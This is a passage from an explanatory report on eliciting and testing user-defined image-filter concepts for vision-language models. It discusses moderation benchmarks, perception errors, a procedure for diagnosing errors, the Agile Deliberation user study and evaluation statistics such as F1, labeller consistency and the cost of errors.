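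*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, explains why pasting a new policy into the prompt may change little. A moderation model trained under fixed rules can learn to label content by its appearance and keep doing so when the prompt contains different rules. The developers therefore trained their model on the same content under edited policies, recalculating the correct answer for each policy. The model checks the rules one by one and names the rule that the content breaks. Its accuracy under changing rules was 74%, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

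General models respond to more detailed rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 real posts, giving them the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky at several levels of detail. On a random sample of posts, adding detailed enforcement rules to the bare category names improved F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. A version of Llama Guard scored only 0.14 on the same sample, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and the full policy did not close the gap. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts out of 1,000, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Llama Guard and its base model is large.

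For someone with a personal concept, a strong general model is therefore a safer first choice than a model trained for moderation. Moderation models trained on changing policies are an exception, but they still need testing with the user's own definition.

### When the model misreads the picture

A model that tries to apply every rule can still be wrong about what an image shows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the mistake involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

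The questions came from those that some model had already answered incorrectly, and more than half included a picture, so the 73% does not estimate how often models misread ordinary photographs. The best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A language model assigned the causes, although a second one chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. A model that has mistaken bacon for red pepper can reason at length about whether red pepper is healthy without correcting the mistake. Kelly and colleagues counted a group of four similar questions as solved only if the model answered all of them correctly in four attempts each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of solved groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and rule-based text tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8%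 in vision.

Switching models may not help either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times on 2,876 perception questions. For 16% of the questions, none of the eight ever gave a correct answer, though a newer model was added later. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual puzzles by cause. When five or more models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Two models that agree about a picture may therefore share a mistake, so a person is a better second opinion.

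A model can misread an image because its expectations outweigh what is visible, as CLUE's tests with fatal injuries showed. Its mistakes can also be inconsistent. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The user should therefore run the same image a few more times before editing a definition because of one wrong answer.

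### Finding the source of an error

The following procedure is a suggestion, based on the distinction between intent, definition and behaviour. For each wrong answer:

1. Show the user the image again, mixed with others and without the old label or the model's answer. Ask for a decision and a reason.
2. Give the image and the definition to a second person who doesn't know the user's answer. Ask them to apply the text as written and name the criterion that decides the case, or to say that the text doesn't settle it.
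3. Ask the model for its verdict on each criterion as well as its final answer, and compare these verdicts with the picture.

| User's second look | Second person, using the text | Model's verdicts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates or changes the answer without a new reason | Any answer | Often reasonable | Undecided intent |
| Gives the same answer, with a reason missing from the text | Agrees with the model, or can't decide | Match the picture and the text | Incomplete text |
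| Gives the same answer, with a reason stated in the text | Agrees with the user | At least one is wrong, or the final answer doesn't follow from them | Misapplied text |

Three invented errors from a healthy-food filter show how this works. The filter uses the sample definition from earlier, which accepts dishes made mostly of healthy ingredients and excludes processed food such as whipped cream.

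In the first case, the model accepts a bowl of fruit, oats and honey that the user had rejected. Looking again, the user accepts it, then wonders whether so much honey makes it a dessert. The second person accepts the bowl because most of the ingredients are healthy, which matches the model's verdicts. The user has not decided how much added sugar is acceptable, so adding a sentence to the definition now would only record a guess. The user can settle this by comparing several sweetened bowls side by side, choosing a limit and then writing it down. Until then, the image should stay out of the score.

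The second image shows a plate of half-eaten grilled fish and vegetables. The user rejects it both times because the pictures are for the front page of a recipe site and leftovers look unappealing. The second person and the model both accept it, and the model correctly identifies the fish and vegetables. The definition doesn't mention leftovers, so the remedy is to add an exclusion for partly eaten food and then test it on other pictures, such as a cake with one slice missing or a person taking the first bite of a salad.

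The third error is a berry smoothie topped with whipped cream, which the model accepts. The user rejects it again and points to the cream. The second person also rejects it and cites the exclusion. The model marks processed food as "none visible" and describes the topping as yoghurt. The definition should stay as it is. The user could send a larger or closely cropped version of the image, ask a separate question about whipped cream, or try a model with better vision. If people can't tell the cream from yoghurt either, the definition needs a rule for unclear pictures instead.

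The model could also misjudge the same smoothie by reporting whipped cream and still accepting the drink. In that case it has identified the ingredient correctly but combined the criteria wrongly, so better vision won't fix the error. Ordinary software can apply the exclusion to the model's separate verdicts on each criterion, or the user can state that any exclusion overrides the inclusions.

Each check can mislead. The second person may misread the text, as people did in 10% to 12% of cases on PolicyShiftBench, even though reviewers considered 95% of the labels reasonable. Asking which criterion decided the answer makes misreadings easier to catch. If two careful readers cite different criteria, the wording may be ambiguous. Majumdar and colleagues saw this pattern when two models disagreed about whether a post was rude. One model more often cited the definition of rudeness, and the other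 more often cited its exceptions.

The model's verdicts and written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The user can check them by changing the definition, as the policy benchmarks do. For example, the user can move whipped cream from the exclusions to the inclusions in a copy of the definition, then run a few clear pictures of cream-topped smoothies under both versions. If the model accepts the smoothies both times, it probably isn't applying that criterion. If it rejects them under the original and accepts them under the edited version, it can follow the rule, and the original error was more likely a misreading of that particular picture. The pictures should contain nothing else that the definition excludes, because a model following the definition would then reject them under both versions.

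Diagnosing every error this way would take too long. A user with forty errors could start with ten chosen at random and fix the most common fault first. If the model misapplied the definition in seven of the ten, working on the model or the prompt would help more than going through another batch of borderline images.

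## Testing whether elicitation brings the model closer to what the user wants

Fixing errors one by one doesn't show a user whether the whole effort was worthwhile. The filter might have done nearly as well with the user's first sentence, or with a definition that a language model expanded on its own. Finding out requires comparing the finished definition with these alternatives on images not used to write it.

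Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind for images, asking whether people who used Agile Deliberation ended up with a classifier closer to their own judgement.

### How the study worked

The researchers recruited nine people without professional moderation experience through an open call in their own organisation. Each person attended two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one with manual deliberation, in random order. In the manual sessions, participants searched for borderline images and edited their definitions. They could also consult detailed prompts written by an updated version of Modeling Collaborator.

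Each participant worked on two concepts in separate sessions. One was healthy food, and the other was "paid to play", a real moderation category for clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants started from a name and a short description, spent about 45 minutes on a definition, then labelled 200 test images, completed a survey and gave a 15-minute interview.

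Different people used the two systems on each concept, so each combination of system and concept has only four or five people. Ideally, each person would have used both systems on the same concept, but the researchers decided against this because the first session would already have settled the person's view.

Two automated baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Modeling Collaborator, judged the same test images. Gemini received only the short description (zero-shot), while Modeling Collaborator expanded the description without input from the participant.

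### What the definitions gained

The table shows average F1 against the participants' own labels.

| Concept and method | Zero-shot | Automated decomposition | Participant's definition | Gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Healthy food, Agile | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

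With Agile Deliberation, participants' definitions scored 10.5 points higher than the short description on average, and 7 points higher than automated decomposition. Manual deliberation raised the score for "paid to play" but slightly lowered it for "healthy food".

All four groups gained precision but lost recall, which fell by 17 and 15 points in the Agile groups and by 16 and 13 points in the manual groups. Elicitation compares more favourably with automated decomposition, which had no input from participants. On "paid to play", both had a recall of 0.63, but precision was 0.57 with the Agile participants' definitions and 0.47 with automated decomposition.

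Precision and recall also show how many errors of each kind a user would face. For every 100 in-scope images, a filter with precision P and recall R makes 100(1 − R) misses and 100R(1/P − 1) false alarms. Applying this to the group averages gives rough figures:

| Concept and method | False alarms, zero-shot → own definition | Misses, zero-shot → own definition | False alarms removed per added miss |
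|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile | 149 → 48 | 20 → 37 | 5.9 |
| Paid to play, manual | 206 → 94 | 16 → 32 | 7.0 |
| Healthy food, Agile | 201 → 107 | 1 → 16 | 6.3 |
| Healthy food, manual | 34 → 20 | 8 → 21 | 1.1 |

Someone collecting recipe photographs would probably be glad to lose one good picture for every six bad ones avoided. A moderator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would have been better off with the short description in all four cases, even though its F1 was lower in three of them.

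### What participants thought of the two systems

All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation. They rated the effort needed to get good performance at 3.11 on average, compared with 4.67 for manual deliberation, and feelings of insecurity, stress or annoyance at 1.67, compared with 3.00. Both differences were statistically significant. The differences on the other four questions could be due to chance, including those on mental demand (3.22 compared with 4.56) and success in articulating ideas (5.56 compared with 5.11).

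These ratings are easier to compare than the F1 scores, because each person rated both systems. However, participants came from the organisation that built the system and may have rated it generously. Preference is also a poor guide to accuracy, as the Promptimizer study showed.

### Why the two systems are hard to compare

On "paid to play", Agile Deliberation gained 11 points and manual work gained 8, a difference of only 3. The final F1 scores in those groups had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points. With four or five people per group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance. The researchers report no significance test for F1.

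A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual results and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 3-point advantage would take about 64 people per group.

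The gap for healthy food is much larger, at 13 points, but the two groups had different ideas of what counts as healthy. Gemini's default already matched the manual group's labels with an F1 of 0.82, which left at most 18 points to gain. Its F1 against the Agile group's labels was only 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manual group had a simpler idea of healthy food and so had little to work out. Another possibility is that the manual group's idea stayed simple because searching by hand showed them fewer difficult cases.

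Each participant worked on both concepts, using Agile Deliberation for one and working manually on the other. The group that used Agile Deliberation for healthy food took a stricter view of that concept than the other group did. The zero-shot scores imply that the same group also accepted about a fifth fewer paid-to-play images, even though they worked on that concept manually. If Agile Deliberation simply made people stricter, they should have accepted more paid-to-play images than the other group. This is weak evidence because the study had so few participants, but some of the difference between the groups may have existed before anyone used the system.

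The researchers tested Agile Deliberation only as a whole, because moderators had told them that finding borderline images and refining a definition are closely connected. That is a good reason to combine the two steps in one tool, but they can still be tested separately.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) provides a model for such a test. It studied preferences for news articles and varied both the method for asking questions and the method for predicting answers, with 39 to 48 users in each of six combinations. For an image filter, researchers could vary whether the system or the user finds the borderline images, and which of them edits the definition. Two of the four combinations would be the existing Agile and manual conditions. The other two would show whether people do better when the system finds the images and they edit the definition, or the reverse. With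 40 people per combination and 90-minute sessions, the experiment would take 240 hours, compared with 27 for the original study.

### The same definitions on other models

The participants developed their definitions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues later gave the same definitions to two Qwen3-VL models and scored the models against the same labels. The table shows the change in F1, in points, from each model's zero-shot score.

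| Model | Paid to play, Agile | Paid to play, manual | Healthy food, Agile | Healthy food, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | +8 | +10 | −3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | +6 | +15 | +5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | +10 | +12 | +5 | −5 |

Most of the definitions still helped, so their benefit wasn't limited to one model. But Agile Deliberation's advantage on "paid to play" disappeared. On the 8B model, the manual group gained 15 points, from 0.36 to 0.51, while the Agile group gained only 6, from 0.46 to 0.52, so the two finished almost level.

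The researchers' explanation is that Agile Deliberation produces richer, more complex definitions, which a more capable model can use better. On "paid to play", the Agile group gained more with the 30B model than with the 8B model, which fits this explanation, but on "healthy food" the gain was no larger with the 30B model. The definitions may also have been fitted to Gemini, since the system used Gemini's scores to choose between drafts and may have kept some wording because it suited that model.

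Running the saved definitions on a current model would help distinguish between these explanations and would need no new participants. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on a 2026 model, with either the old definitions or new users.

A newer model would probably apply a long definition more reliably, but it would still have to learn what a particular user wants. *CIDER* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a different subject, people's choices about disclosing personal information. In one test condition, GPT-5.4 predicted individual users' choices with 75.9% accuracy in the scenarios where people agreed most and 69.1% where they agreed least. In the other, accuracy was 70.5% and 67.9%, with a dip to 65.8% in between. Even a strong model has more trouble where users differ, and asking the user should help most in those cases.

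### Labels that may have moved with the definition

Participants labelled the test images after finishing their definitions. One advantage is that someone who has just spent 45 minutes thinking about healthy food has a better-developed view of it than someone who has only read the name. But the session may also have shaped the labels used to judge it.

Suppose a participant starts with no objection to including fruit juice. The system shows several glasses of juice and explains why they might not count, and the participant adds an exclusion. On the test images, the participant rejects juice. The final definition also excludes it, but the short description includes it, so F1 rises over the zero-shot baseline. The score would be the same whether the participant had discovered a real preference, accepted a suggestion, or was applying the rule they had just written instead of judging each picture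 afresh.

Manual deliberation has some of the same problem, since those participants also labelled after writing their definitions. But they didn't see the system's chosen images and explanations, so any influence from these would affect only the Agile group.

Labelling before the session, as in Wang and colleagues' Promptimizer study, avoids this influence but counts any later change of mind as an error. Even so, accuracy in that study rose from 57.0% to 63.8% over three rounds.

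### Can a fixed benchmark measure a changing intent?

Wang and colleagues argue that neither fixed datasets nor simulated users can replace live sessions. A dataset's labels record what someone wanted at one time, but deliberation is meant to help people work out what they want. If a user adopts a stricter definition of healthy food, a benchmark with the old labels would count the improved definition as worse.

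Li and colleagues' results with simulated users support part of this argument. They had GPT-4 answer as people with invented interests and backgrounds. It imitated people well when judging articles and email addresses, but poorly on the moral question of when stealing bread is acceptable. A current model might do better, but a simulated user with a fixed description still has no new preferences to discover. It can be used to test whether a system recovers known preferences, but not whether the system helps someone form them.

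The argument rules out fixed labels, but the images can stay the same while the user labels them more than once. Comparing an early and a final definition with each set of labels then shows whether the definition changed, the user changed, or both. In an invented example, a user labels the same images before a session, immediately afterwards and two weeks later:

| F1 | Labels before | Labels just after | Labels two weeks later |
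|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Final definition | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The user's view has moved away from the short description, and most of the change has lasted. The gain was 0.24 just after the session and 0.13 two weeks later. The later figure is the better estimate of what the user will get from the filter. If the later labels had returned to the original pattern, the final definition would have captured only a view the user held briefly.

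A lasting change could still have come from the system's suggestions. Comparing it with the change in a group that worked by hand for the same amount of time would show how much the system added to the change.

### A test that a team could run

To find out whether an elicitation tool is worth using, a team could start by recruiting several people who would each define the same concept in their own way, such as the editors of different recipe sites.

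1. Set aside 200 test images that neither the tool nor the participants can use while writing definitions.
2. Have each participant write a short description of the concept and label the test images.
3. Assign participants at random to the tool or to a control group that searches and edits by hand. Give both groups the same amount of time and the same vision model.
4. Have everyone label the test images again after the session and once more two weeks later, in a new order and without seeing earlier labels or the model's answers.
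5. Score the short description, an automatically expanded version and the final definition against each set of labels.

The first round of labelling takes time and may prompt people to think about cases they would otherwise have missed. Both groups do it, so the comparison remains fair, but both may improve less during the session than they would without it. A team with enough participants could check this by having some of them skip the first round.

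Almost any method improves a definition if people spend longer on it, so timing matters. Wang and colleagues gave both groups a 45-minute limit, which was a strength of their study. Li and colleagues scored their predictions after every minute of a five-minute session. A team could save each participant's definition every ten minutes and score the saved versions afterwards. If the tool's advantage appears in the first ten minutes and then shrinks, the tool may mainly save time.

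The team can also score each person's definition against the other participants' labels. If a definition matches everyone's labels about equally well, the tool has probably improved the filter in general without capturing that person's taste. Wang and colleagues could run this check on their existing data, because all participants with the same concept labelled the same images.

People and models should do the same task. *HumanVQA* (2026) recommends showing people the question before the image, letting them take their time, and giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. In its experiments, changing only the answer format altered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Participants should also be able to zoom in, since a user who can't see the bacon in a salad will give a label that the model shouldn't be expected to match.

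### Choosing the test images

A random sample may contain very few images of a rare concept, so Stretcu and colleagues ran their classifiers on a large collection and sampled by score. For each classifier, they divided the images into ten equal score bands between 0 and 1 and took 20 images from each band. About half of the test images were in scope, although most of the concepts were rare in the collection. Wang and colleagues followed this approach to select their 200 images per concept.

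Such a sample is good for comparing definitions because it contains many difficult images, but it doesn't show how precise a filter will be in use. Real collections contain far more easy images and far fewer in-scope ones, so the filter may produce more or fewer false alarms per correct result than it does on the sample. To estimate precision in use, the user can run the finished filter on new images and label a random 100 of those it accepts.

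Misses are harder to estimate. If none of 20 images sampled from the lowest band is in scope, the true share in that band could still be as high as 14%. In a band of a million images, that would be 140,000 misses. The user needs a much larger sample of rejected images to rule this out, or at least a targeted search for the kinds of image that would be worst to miss.

### How consistent is the user?

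Even a perfect definition won't match every label, because people don't always label the same image the same way. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of what they are labelling. In one of their experiments, summarised in Amershi's *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time.

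Self-agreement is sometimes taken as the highest score a model could reach, but the real limit is higher. Suppose the user has a settled view of every image and mislabels any image with probability e, independently each time. Two rounds of labels then agree at the rate

a = (1 − e)² + e²

while a perfect model agrees with either round at the rate 1 − e. If a is 81.7%, e is about 10%, so a perfect model would match about 90% of the labels. A classifier with 88% accuracy on those labels might have almost nothing left to learn.

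This calculation assumes that the changes are random slips. In Amershi's example, six of the nine experts' labels changed significantly on a test of symmetry, which checks whether more labels changed in one direction than in the other. For yes-or-no labels, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b images changed from in scope to out of scope and c changed the other way. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If a user changes 20 labels, 16 of them to out of scope, the value is 7.2, and the user has probably become stricter. If the split is 11 to 9, the value is 0.2 and the changes look like noise. A user can also change their mind in both directions at once, for example by rejecting juice and accepting cheese. The test would miss this, so it helps to read the reasons for the changes as well.

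The interval between rounds affects the result. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 crowd workers repeat four text-labelling tasks after two weeks, to make them less likely to remember their answers. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. This rate would probably be higher on ordinary material, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two older studies that the paper reviews found that consistency fell as the interval grew, so relabelling on the same afternoon would probably make a user look more consistent than they are.

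A user can label consistently and still be wrong about what they want. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. A recipe editor might reject every picture with cream in all three rounds because the definition contains that rule, yet still publish creamy dishes. Comparing the labels with a few real publishing decisions would reveal the mismatch.

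### Counting misses and false alarms separately

F1 and accuracy both build in assumptions about how much each error matters. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend starting from the consequences of each error. In a simplified form, the average cost per image is

cost = [c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses] / number of images

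where c is a number between 0 and 1. Accuracy corresponds to c = 0.5, which treats the errors as equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.2.

In an invented test with 200 images, 60 of them in scope, definition A produces 30 false alarms and 6 misses, while definition B produces 10 false alarms and 12 misses.

| | F1 | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is four times as bad |
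|---|---|---|---|
| Definition A | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| Definition B | 0.81 | 0.055 | 0.058 |

B has the higher F1 and does better when misses and false alarms matter equally, but A is slightly better for someone who cares much more about misses. B avoids 20 false alarms and adds 6 misses, so it is better as long as a miss is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A user who would put the ratio somewhere between 1 and 3 can choose B without settling on an exact number.

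Participants should state their ratio, or a range for it, before they see any scores, because they may be tempted to pick one that favours the definition they spent longer on. Their ratios may well differ. In the Promptimizer study, one participant preferred a filter that removed too little, and others liked being able to choose which kind of mistake to fix first. The test images also have to reflect the collection, because a sample with too many difficult images can exaggerate one kind of error. If the images come from score bands, the team should weight each band's errors by its share of the collection before adding them up.
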